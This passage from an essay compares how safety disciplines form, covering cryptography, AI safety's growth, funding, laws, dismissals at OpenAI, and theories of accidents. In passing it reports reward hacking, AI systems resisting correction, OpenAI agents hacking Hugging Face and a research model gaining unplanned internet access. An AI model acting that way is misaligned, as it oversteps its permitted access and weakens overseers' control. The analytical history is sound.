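Phillip Rogaway, a cryptographer at the University of California, Davis, argued in a 2015 lecture, *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work*, that cryptography "rearranges power" because it determines who can learn what about whom. Two years earlier, Edward Snowden had revealed mass surveillance by the NSA and its allies. Rogaway thought his colleagues had done too little to resist it because they treated their subject as a source of mathematical puzzles and left the consequences to others.

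One of his examples was identity-based encryption, which lets people use an email address as a public key. A central authority creates every user's private key and can therefore read all their messages. Such a scheme may fully meet its formal definition of security, and cryptographers looking only for failures would find nothing wrong with it.

In 2016 WhatsApp extended end-to-end encryption, which prevents even the company from reading messages, to more than a billion users. A cryptographer could argue from this that the field's ordinary work protects people from surveillance whatever the researchers intend. But a small group of programmers outside the universities developed the protocol, which tends to support Rogaway's complaint about academic priorities. His lecture is one insider's view of his field's culture, but he identifies a real gap. A field that takes full responsibility for technical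 failure may still have nobody responsible for how its successes affect society.

### Why computer security became a separate field

Most computers exist to do something other than keep secrets. A payroll system that any employee can break into still pays everyone on time, so its builders can neglect security and have a working product.

Protecting data inside a computer became a serious problem in the 1960s, when many people began to share one machine. The American military wanted to know whether users with different security clearances could safely work on the same computer. In 1970 a task force led by Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, reported in *Security Controls for Computer Systems* that existing systems could not guarantee this. In a 1972 study for the Air Force, James Anderson proposed that every attempt to use data should need approval from a small part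 of the system, which should be simple enough for people to check thoroughly.

The new field had a regular research conference from 1980. Its best-known early disaster came in November 1988, when a self-copying program written by a student, Robert Morris, disabled several thousand computers on the early internet. The Department of Defense responded within weeks by funding a centre at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate the handling of such incidents. As with process safety, specialists had already started the field, and the disaster enlarged it. Professional certificates and company security chiefs followed in the next decade.

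Computer security specialists use ciphers constantly but spend much of their time on other problems, such as stolen passwords and faulty programs. The cryptographer Adi Shamir observed that attackers usually bypass cryptography instead of breaking it. So a bank might need a security department even if every cipher it used were perfect.

### The disclosures of December 2026

During 2026, AI systems became good at finding weaknesses in ciphers. At first, the AI developers followed the field's custom and published the results. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed quantum-safe signature scheme, and a better attack on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack threatened a system in use.

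The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone could check the HAWK attack by running it, as with SIKE. The AES result needed more expert attention, because a computer-checked proof is only as informative as the statement it proves. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Green said it was a good time to find out which of the new public-key ciphers were weak, because the world was already replacing its old ones.

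The next discoveries concerned cryptography already in use. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move faster to quantum-safe standards, though officials saw no immediate threat (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

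The joint statement announced no pause in research. But Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such work at the NSA's request. The agency was also considering security clearances for researchers and a right to see important findings first. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026), VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied.

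These measures go further than the 1980s review, which left researchers free to continue their work and publish it against the NSA's advice. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought the government was entitled to decide who sees such research. The security expert Christopher Soghoian expected the effort to fail because foreign companies would do the same work.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for helping to found the theory of modern cryptography, separated the question of how to disclose weaknesses from the question of whether to slow research, which the dispute tends to conflate. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supported careful disclosure because defenders may need time to repair systems before attackers learn of a weakness. She opposed slowing the research itself because adversaries could make the same discoveries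 and because cryptographers come to trust ciphers that survive scrutiny. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her field has long held the same position.

How much a pause helps defenders depends on how soon others could repeat the discoveries. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, a long pause would gain defenders little, but if the work is harder to repeat, secrecy could give them valuable time. Secrecy also prevents outside cryptographers from checking how serious the weaknesses are, as they could with SIKE. And an agency that breaks codes has a reason besides repair to want to see the weaknesses first, since it could exploit them.

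Defenders already had replacements available. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses do not affect NIST's quantum-safe standards, which use different mathematics. NIST had finished the first of those standards more than two years earlier, but many organisations had been slow to adopt them. The two companies had planned to finish switching to them several years later, but moved the date up to the first half of 2027.

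## How AI safety became a field

The founders of AI safety came mostly from philosophy and mathematics. They worried about machines that nobody had built, so for years they had little to test, and experiments came later. Cryptographers, by contrast, can attack a new cipher before anybody relies on it.

Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good both wrote about controlling machines in the 1960s, but neither started a research programme. Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960 that people who could not interrupt a machine should be sure they had given it the right purpose. Good, a statistician, predicted in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines. He said it would be the last invention people needed to make, if they could keep it under control.

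Organised work began in small institutes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, was founded in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), a history based on 323 documented events, lists only nine between 2005 and 2013, six of them about theory or strategy. The history's records are thinner for the early years than for recent ones, but the field was clearly tiny.

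In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico. Like Asilomar, it came before any disaster, but its open letter called for research rather than a pause. The foundation Open Philanthropy then became the field's first big donor. Its spending on technical safety rose from $1.19 million in 2015 to $43.2 million in 2017, though $30 million of the 2017 total was a single grant to OpenAI.

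### From a cleaning robot to chatbots

Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues gave the field a practical agenda in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They described five ways a machine could cause accidents and illustrated them with an imaginary cleaning robot.

| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest route |
| Reward hacking | Stop looking for messes because it earns rewards for seeing none |
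| Limited oversight | Throw away a phone because it cannot ask its owner about every object |
| Unsafe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical socket |
| Changed surroundings | Use habits from an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

Researchers could build small versions of these problems and measure whether a method helped, which they could not do with a superintelligent machine.

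Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a safety method from this period, was so successful that ordinary AI developers adopted it, much as bridge designers adopted wind-tunnel testing. People compare pairs of answers, and one model learns to predict which they prefer. Developers then train the main model to produce answers that the first one scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017 as a way to teach goals that are hard to write down. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts 25 papers on the method in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, by which time it was a standard way to train chatbots.

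Companies also set up safety teams, but these could be short-lived. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling systems smarter than people, and promised it 20 per cent of the company's computing power over four years. It disbanded the team in May 2024 after both leaders left.

The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 led governments to get involved in AI safety. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes in 2023, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park. Countries at the summit also commissioned a series of scientific reviews. More than 100 experts contributed to one of these, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union nominated its advisers. In 2025 both institutes dropped "safety" from their names, becoming the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards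 and Innovation. The field already had funders, institutes and a research agenda before ChatGPT, so the public alarm that later enlarged it cannot have created it.

### How large the field is

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that the field had about 1,100 full-time workers, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, advocacy and similar tasks. The estimates were based on staff pages, LinkedIn and publications, and involved a good deal of guesswork. The counts of technical researchers at companies look low, with 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. One reader inferred from past revisions that the true technical total might be 50 to 100 per cent higher, or 900 to 1,200.

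Even that is a small number. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), the columnist Parmy Olson suggested that the AI companies' safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight. But training is expanding quickly. One estimate was that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research fellowships in 2026, about twice the number of full-time workers counted a year earlier. Experienced researchers who can supervise them are much harder to find.

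Most of the growth in publications comes from people outside this dedicated workforce. *How Much of ML Research Is About AI Safety* (2026) counted 9 safety papers in 2019 and 954 in 2026. Safety organisations or their funders backed 5 of the 9, but only 150 of the 954, or about 16 per cent. Safety was still a very small part of AI research at the end of 2023, according to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which draws on a much larger collection of papers.

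Funding has grown faster than staff. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it expected to pass $1 billion for the year, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The 13 funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) together expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, up from roughly $570 million in 2025. These totals count some money twice and rest partly on guesses.

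More than half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The next largest expected donor, at $250 million, is the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, a company that safety researchers need to scrutinise. The field therefore depends unusually heavily on the judgement of a few donors.

### What the researchers study

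*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed the academic literature to check whether AI safety is research on human extinction, as public debate often treats it. On 1 November 2023, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched the indexes Web of Science and Scopus for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers, plus 117 more by following citations from 11 influential works. They kept 383 after removing papers that were not mainly about AI, did not aim to make it safe or applied only to one narrow use.

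One review sorted AI safety papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training data. Other groups dealt with attackers who alter an input to fool a model, or with machines that do damage while learning by trial and error. The smallest group, undesirable behaviour, included systems that resist correction or tamper with their own rewards. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) reported that about two-thirds of the papers proposed or tested a practical technique and that very few discussed extinction.

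Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety engineering. Their literature search may make the two fields look more alike than they are. "Robust" is a standard statistical term for methods that tolerate bad data, so searching for it was bound to return many papers on noise. They acknowledge that the search also missed most preprints and the online forums where much of the discussion of extinction takes place.

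Working on safety is also different from belonging to a safety discipline. Many papers on noisy data belong to a specialism within machine learning and are comparable to the airframe research that Rae and colleagues left out of safety science. The review shows that many engineers work on AI's everyday failures, but the institutes and funders came largely from people worried about more distant risks.

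### How the meaning of "safety" widened

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) starts from the usual meaning of "safe" in safety engineering, which is that a system poses no unacceptable risk to health, property or the environment. It argues that in AI the word has spread to new kinds of harm, such as discrimination, damage to democracy and human extinction, as well as to milder harms, such as anxiety or emotional dependence on a chatbot.

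Extinction does not fit this account well, since preventing deaths has always been central to safety engineering. Fearnley and Habli reply that existential risk also includes the loss of human agency. AI safety developed in a different order, as several founders began with the risk of extinction and others later brought in bias and mental health.

The wider meaning has two benefits, in their view. People who manage risks consider more of a system's effects and how they interact. Developers who write safety cases have to specify which harms they have considered and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable.

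AI safety has factions that quarrel, and the field is vague and expected to cover too much. The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this expectation to asking America's workplace safety agency to prevent discrimination and retrain laid-off workers as well. Companies can also "safetywash" by presenting a general improvement in a model's abilities as progress on safety.

Fearnley and Habli do not decide whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. The field's breadth is a practical problem for a profession. Someone who checks hiring software for bias may share few methods with someone who tries to contain an autonomous agent, so it is hard to design one course or certificate for both.

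### The quarrel with older safety engineering

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, accuse AI safety researchers of assuming that AI is too new for traditional ideas about safety. The title adapts Ralph Nader's book on cars, and AUC is a common score for how well a model sorts cases. From disasters such as Chernobyl and Challenger, they draw six lessons that they think AI companies have not learned:

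- organisations underestimate risks;
- incentives favour growth over safety;
- constant rushing uses up safety margins;
- staff learn not to report bad news;
- parts that work correctly can still form an unsafe system;
- designers shift responsibility onto operators and users.

Some critics mainly object that AI researchers concentrate on the model and neglect the organisation and people around it. For example, one American health-care model used past spending to estimate how ill patients were. Black patients spent far less on care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers were watching for bias. Predicting spending more accurately would not have solved the problem.

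Kroll and colleagues also argue that technology companies already know how to manage risk when they want to. Many give each online service an "error budget". A service that promises to work 99.9 per cent of the time, for example, can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once that time is used up, engineers can delay new features, because managers agreed to the limit in advance. An outage costs the company money, but where the harm falls on other people, Kroll and colleagues expect that companies may need pressure from regulators.

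A systems safety engineer who also worries about catastrophic AI risk made a similar complaint in 2026 but blamed both sides. The engineer said that many traditional safety professionals underestimate how new the problem is, and that AI researchers who notice this sometimes reject everything the older field knows about assurance and governance.

Fearnley and Habli note that much of AI researchers' work already relies on established methods of assessing risk, and by 2024 researchers were proposing safety cases for advanced AI. A basic objection is that methods for today's systems will not work on a superintelligent one. Kasirzadeh replies that safety engineering has always advanced in steps, as when simple aircraft inspections grew into strict airworthiness rules.

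That reply works only if early failures are small enough to survive and similar enough to later ones to learn from. Missile engineers could not count on either condition. Kroll and colleagues avoid this problem by declining to discuss risks from hypothetical future AI, but worry about those risks led people to found the field. The line between present and hypothetical risks has also become less clear since July 2026, when OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The critics have a stronger argument about organisations, because a company that ignores warnings is dangerous whichever kind of failure comes first.

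### New laws and safety cases

American states have begun to turn voluntary practices into legal requirements. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describe three laws for developers of the most advanced models.

| Law | In force from | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days |
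| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

The New York law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation. That is a small sum for such a company, so the law may rely more on publicity than on the fine.

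The Illinois audits will need qualified auditors. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance and judged that the best existing practice reached only the first. At the second, auditors would see more confidential information and examine the whole company. The top two were not yet feasible. They also called for an accreditation scheme and a body to oversee the auditors. The American steamboat law of 1838, which gave inspectors no criteria, shows the danger of doing without such accreditation and oversight.

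In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases, a practice from older industries, and that a model must pass a review before moving from research to use by staff and then to release. The company had paused its most advanced training from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, so near misses may have contributed more to the change than the critics' arguments did. How well safety cases work is still largely an open question, even in the older industries.

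### The five signs in late 2026

AI safety clearly has its own methods, but it has only some of the other signs of a safety discipline.

| Sign | Met? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of its own | Yes | Tests for dangerous abilities, and interpretability research, which examines how a model works inside |
| Journal or regular conferences | Mostly | Regular workshops and specialist meetings, though much work appears at general AI conferences, as preprints or on forums |
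| Formal training | Partly | University research groups and many short fellowships, but no standard qualification |
| Professional body | Barely | Associations exist, but there is no established system for certifying practitioners |
| Posts independent of design | Partly | Government institutes and outside evaluators, alongside safety staff whom the developers employ |

Money is helping to fill some of these gaps. Coefficient Giving has given $50 million for two years to Kairos, which supports student groups and training programmes. Independence for outside evaluators is harder to secure with money. Those who want confidential information usually have to negotiate a private contract with the developer, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

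### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

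The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts which is right. A company can have good reasons to restrict information about its models, including the risk of theft, and safety staff have to follow those restrictions too. But researchers who are unsure what they are allowed to tell an evaluator may withhold information the evaluator needs. In both accounts, the company that builds the models also investigated and dismissed the people who check them.

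Kroll and colleagues think internal critics of any kind need independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and influence over decisions. They cite experiments in which teams gained little from a member who had only been told to play devil's advocate. An employee can have real authority, as Arnold Wedum did at Camp Detrick, where he could stop dangerous work.

Although a developer couldn't fire outside auditors, they could still lose its business. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want new ways of paying for audits, so that auditors depend less on the companies they judge.

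## Which explanations fit the cases

Missiles, nuclear reactors, chemical plants, germ laboratories and cars acquired separate safety disciplines, but boilers, software, bridges and ciphers did not. Boilers did have an inspection profession, and some industries employ software safety specialists.

The ratings below describe each technology as people understood it just before its safety field formed (around 1850 for boilers, 1960 for missiles and 1940 for cars). Bridges and ciphers have no such date, so their ratings cover the whole period since about 1880. The biotechnology column is about the military germ laboratories where biosafety began. "Varies" means the rating depends on how people use the software or cipher.

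| | Boilers | Missiles and reactors | Chemical plants | Biotechnology | Bridges | Cars | Software | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictability | Some | High | Some | Some | Low | Low | High | High |
| Opacity | Some | Low | Low | Some | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Autonomy | Low | Low | Low | High | Low | Low | Some | Low |
| Harm from one failure | Some | High | High | High | Some | Low | Varies | Varies |
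| Trial and error too harmful | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | Varies | No |
| Harm to third parties | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Varies | Partly |
| Famous disaster came first | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Insurers or law came first | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Safety separable from function | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Varies | No |
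| Outcome | Inspection profession, later mostly absorbed | Separate field | Separate field | Separate field | Absorbed, with a small specialism | Separate field | Specialism in some industries | Absorbed |

### The four properties

Missiles are the best evidence that unpredictability matters, since system safety developed to find unexpected problems in a design before it was built. But cryptographers also cannot predict which schemes will be broken, as SIKE showed, and cryptography has no separate safety field. Cars do have a separate safety field, although most crashes involved little that was unexpected.

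The scale of harm from a single accident explains the cases somewhat better. The Air Force put up with thousands of deaths in aircraft accidents, but it first required a safety programme in a contract for a nuclear missile. Cars again fit poorly, because they got a safety discipline even though a single crash seldom kills more than a few people. Bridges also fit poorly, because their safety remained the designers' job even after the Quebec collapse killed 75 workers.

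Opacity is hard to test as an explanation because none of the eight technologies was highly opaque when its safety field formed. Boilers had been much more opaque in the early nineteenth century, and inspection became effective only as engineers came to understand them. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes a similar pattern in government, where risk management has tended to be more effective when people understand what causes the harm, even if the technology is new. Opacity may therefore make people want a safety field while making it harder to build one.

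Autonomy barely varies among the older cases. Design, operators and the laws of physics determine everything a bridge, a boiler or a reactor does. A missile steers itself, but only towards a target that somebody chose. An ordinary program carries out instructions that somebody wrote, although a few, such as the worm that disabled thousands of computers in 1988, copy themselves without further help. Germs are the only one of the eight cases that rates high on autonomy, so nobody can separate its effect from that of everything else peculiar to germs.

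The history of biotechnology is weak evidence against autonomy as an explanation. People feared runaway replication much more in the debate over recombinant DNA than at Camp Detrick, but only the work at Detrick produced a safety profession.

### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

Charles Perrow's theory combines unpredictability with a second property, the speed at which trouble spreads through a system. He developed it after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island. Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, reasons in three steps:

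1. Nothing that people design, build and run is perfect. Equipment, procedures, operators and supplies all fail sometimes, so designers add alarms, backups and other safeguards.
2. Occasionally two or more failures, perhaps quite small ones, interact in a way that nobody anticipated. The combination defeats the safeguards and baffles the operators.
3. If the parts of the system depend closely on one another, the trouble spreads before anyone can work out what is happening.

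Perrow calls the result a normal accident, meaning that nobody can remove the possibility of one from a system of this kind, not that such accidents are common.

The second step is plausible because a plant with 1,000 parts has 499,500 possible pairs of failures and about 166 million possible groups of three, far too many for designers to examine one by one. The Three Mile Island accident required four failures. Three of them had happened before, and Perrow thinks the plant could easily have coped with any one of the four if it had happened alone.

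He placed technologies on two scales. The first runs from linear to complex interactions. An assembly line is linear because a breakdown in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with one near the end. A chemical plant is more complex because it may use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one, so a fault in the later stage can affect the earlier one. The second scale runs from loose to tight coupling. In a tightly coupled system, operators cannot delay a step, change the order of steps or easily find a substitute for something missing.

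Perrow classes nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft and weapon systems as both complex and tightly coupled. A dam is tightly coupled but linear, since engineers can understand a failure even when they have no time to stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because it can find another teacher or postpone a decision. Perrow thought some systems that could kill hundreds of people at once should be abandoned, and others cut back or redesigned.

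Perrow's theory was meant to explain accidents, but it might also explain why safety professions form. An engineer responsible for one part is badly placed to notice a hazard that arises from how parts interact, so studying the whole system has to be a separate job. The Air Force discovered this when it made each missile designer responsible for the safety of a single part.

The theory also fits bridges, which resemble dams, and the uneven outcome in software. Programs can be very complex, but most are only loosely connected to anything that can hurt people. When the year 2000 arrived, many computers that stored years as two digits failed. Perrow notes that these failures didn't set one another off, partly because so many people had prepared for them. He concludes that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had thought.

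Crash-injury research and biosafety fit Perrow's theory badly. A driver's chest hitting a steering column involves no hidden interaction, and neither does a technician breathing in a mist of bacteria. The theory also doesn't explain the disasters that later enlarged several safety fields. Perrow himself wrote that Bhopal, Challenger and Chernobyl were not normal accidents, because people had made large, avoidable mistakes in each case. He also published his classification in 1984, after specialists had spent more than twenty years cataloguing the hazards of missiles, reactors and chemical plants. Those systems may have looked especially complex partly because safety specialists had described them so thoroughly.

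### Organisations that seldom fail

Some researchers doubted that accidents in such systems were inevitable. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) described a study of three organisations that did dangerous work with very few errors: American air traffic control, a Californian electricity company and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. The paper concentrated on the carriers, where young crews launch and land jets on a crowded deck and almost the entire crew changes about every forty months.

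The researchers credited the carriers' record to constant training and an unusual way of sharing authority. Even the lowest-ranking sailors on the flight deck had a duty to stop flights if they saw a danger, without asking a superior, and faced no penalty for being wrong. Written procedures recorded lessons from earlier mistakes, and the researchers called them "the book of historical errors". When the Navy shortened one ship's preparation by two weeks to save money, the risks to people and equipment visibly increased.

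Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticised both theories. They argued that the organisations described as complex and tightly coupled were neither. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far apart, which gives them time to correct mistakes. A carrier in peacetime can delay its aircraft or send them elsewhere. The high reliability researchers had themselves reported that people in these organisations knew nearly everything technical about their work, whereas Perrow's theory is about systems that nobody fully understands. Dulac and colleagues also pointed out that carrier landings have a relatively high accident rate.

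A later book, *Organizing for Reliability*, adds that the original studies covered only units within larger organisations, such as flight operations, which are one of many jobs on an aircraft carrier. This weakens the evidence that good organisation can overcome complexity.

Dulac and two colleagues, including Leveson, argued that Perrow was too pessimistic because the only engineering remedy he considered was backup equipment (redundancy). Backups add complexity and can cause accidents. In 1966 a piece of metal fitted as an extra safety feature broke loose inside a reactor in Michigan and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also replace a hazardous material, simplify a design or limit the damage. For example, a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every cause of sinking. The three are not neutral, since they recommend an approach that Leveson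 has spent her career developing, but these examples show that safety measures need not make a system more complex.

The carriers are useful evidence about safety disciplines even if they do not refute Perrow. The Navy had made safety part of every sailor's job, much as it was part of every bridge designer's. It could do so because crews practised the same operations daily and learned from small errors, an opportunity missile engineers did not have.

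### Whether fear creates safety fields

Perhaps the public's view of a technology matters more than how the technology behaves. *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) reported how people judged 81 hazards on 18 characteristics, such as whether a risk was new and whether people had chosen to take it. Many of the characteristics were correlated, so a statistical analysis could reduce most of the differences to two factors. The first, dread risk, was high for hazards that seemed uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. The second, unknown risk, was high for hazards that seemed new, hard to observe and slow to take effect.

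Dread was the better predictor of what lay people wanted from government. The more they dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted it regulated. Asked to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk, experts put cars first and nuclear power twentieth, while two of the three groups of lay people put nuclear power first.

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable*, repeated a 1978 study that had used the 30 items and nine characteristics. They analysed answers that 75 Americans gave online in 2013. People ranked the risks in nearly the same order as 35 years earlier, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two studies (1 would be a perfect match). The same two factors appeared and together accounted for 84 per cent of the variation in the ratings. Nuclear power had become more familiar. It had been an outlier on unknown risk in the first study, but ranked tenth of the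 30 in the second.

The new study did not replicate an important result from 1978, that people wanted the largest reductions in the risks they considered greatest. The correlations were 0.66 and 0.75 in two groups in 1978, but only 0.19 and 0.25 in the new study, too weak to distinguish from chance. People who had rated the risks gave handguns the highest score but on average thought the current level of handgun risk was roughly acceptable. They wanted cars to be about eight times safer and nuclear power only two and a half times safer, although they rated nuclear power as the greater risk. They also wanted skiing to be 12 times safer, which suggests that the answers of this group of 33 people are an unreliable guide to public demand. The result still gives some reason not to assume that people will demand action on whatever they think most dangerous.

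Dread explains the history of reactors fairly well. Public worry was one of the pressures behind the Reactor Safety Study, and it would help explain why a technology that experts ranked twentieth received so much attention. Cars are evidence against this explanation, because they acquired a safety field even though they kill people in familiar, undramatic ways.

The dates are also a problem for this explanation. Crash-injury research began in 1942, the biosafety conferences in 1955, the Air Force's missile safety office in 1960 and ICI's hazard studies by 1964, all before the first of these surveys. People may have felt the same dread earlier, but nobody had measured it in this way, and the founders of these fields were mostly responding to accidents and failed designs at work.

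Demand for regulation does not necessarily lead to a safety discipline. Recombinant DNA seemed frightening and unfamiliar in the 1970s, but it led to new rules rather than a new profession.

### When nobody can learn by trial and error

Slovic also remarked that the worst effects of many modern technologies are rare and often delayed, so trial and error is a poor way to manage them. In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) give three reasons for this difficulty. One mistake may harm a very large area or do irreversible damage. The harm may take decades to appear, as with the pesticide DDT, which people used for some 25 years before the evidence against it became persuasive. There may also be too many hazards to watch. American industry, for example, was using more than 60,000 chemicals.

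One study compared how the United States had handled five kinds of risk. Regulators of toxic chemicals at first mostly waited for harm to appear and then reacted. Regulators of nuclear reactors never did this, even in the early days. They assumed that designers and operators would make mistakes, and required reactors to withstand those mistakes.

The early rules on recombinant DNA followed the same strategy, but regulators later relaxed them, whereas nuclear rules became tighter. Morone and Woodhouse thought the two technologies fared differently because the risks of recombinant DNA were easier to contain and to test. Scientists could simulate the worst case in a well-controlled laboratory. Deliberately melting a large reactor would be dangerous and would show only one of the many ways a meltdown could unfold.

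Reactors and recombinant DNA are probably the most informative pair in the comparison. Both technologies began with great uncertainty and fears of a catastrophe that would harm outsiders. Reactors kept a large body of safety specialists, while ordinary laboratories and their biosafety committees soon handled recombinant DNA. The comparison is imperfect, however, because biosafety already existed when recombinant DNA arrived, so biologists had less need to found a new field. Probabilistic risk assessment, by contrast, had to be developed largely for reactors.

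In *The Aviation Paradox* (2016), Downer asked why people can "know" jetliners but not reactors. In a later book, *Rational Accidents*, Downer argues that engineering tests and models have inherent limits, so errors can escape even the most rigorous assessment. In principle, nobody should be able to achieve the near-perfect reliability that the most dangerous technologies require, yet jetliners appear to achieve it. One advantage is that airlines make millions of flights a year, so their record can quickly expose a bad estimate. A hundred reactors would have needed about 600 years to check the Reactor Safety Study's figure for core melts.

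Cars and germ laboratories are the main counterexamples. Slovic and colleagues observed that there are plenty of statistics on car accidents, whereas reactors and recombinant DNA were too new to have much of a record. Yet a safety field formed around cars, and the safety staff at Camp Detrick also had plenty of accidents to learn from. A safety field can therefore form where failures are frequent, if somebody collects the evidence.

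Being unable to learn by trial and error is not enough to produce a safety discipline either, because people first have to suspect a danger. Industry released ozone-damaging chemicals for many years before anyone thought they might do harm. The scientists who then raised the alarm, based on theory and computer models, already worked in the established field of atmospheric science.

A single explanation may not fit all these fields. Boiler inspectors, biosafety officers and crash researchers began with failures that were already happening and that other people had accepted or misunderstood. System safety and probabilistic risk assessment began with failures that had to be prevented before they happened. Process safety drew on both, since ICI had fatal fires to learn from but also wanted to find faults in plants it had not yet built. The impossibility of trial and error explains the methods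 of system safety and risk assessment well, but it explains little about the other fields.

### Harm to users and harm to outsiders

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, distinguishes technologies whose failures mainly hurt their users from those whose failures mainly hurt other people. People would stop flying if it became too dangerous to be worth it. But people who live near a laboratory cannot opt out of the risk that a virus will escape. Garfinkel concludes that an unsafe technology will usually make the world much worse only if people who don't use it bear most of the risk.

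His argument is about which technologies endanger society, not how professions begin. But it suggests why outsiders might want independent specialists, since the people who profit from a technology may not protect outsiders well enough. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. For a time the United States kept armed bombers in the air to be ready for war, accepting a higher risk of accidents, and in 1968 one crashed in Greenland without causing a nuclear explosion. Denmark, which governed Greenland, had good reason to want safer weapons but no means of designing them.

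Camp Detrick fits this explanation worst, since nearly all the victims there were employees. The steamboat laws mainly protected passengers and crews. Workers do not fit neatly into Garfinkel's distinction, because they choose the technology less freely than an air passenger does but are more involved with it than a neighbour is. An employer may also have more reason to pay for safety when its own staff and equipment are at risk than when strangers are.

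Harm to outsiders explains government action better than it explains the emergence of the first specialists. The European rules on chemical plants, for example, followed accidents that reached the surrounding towns, but ICI's engineers had developed their safety methods earlier.

Garfinkel worries less about accidents than about technologies that harm outsiders when they work properly. Everybody has some reason to prevent accidents, and engineers can usually reduce the risk over time, but the owners of a technology that does harm while working properly have no such reason to change it. A safety discipline that looks only for failures may overlook this kind of harm, which was Rogaway's complaint about cryptography.

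### Disasters, insurers and law

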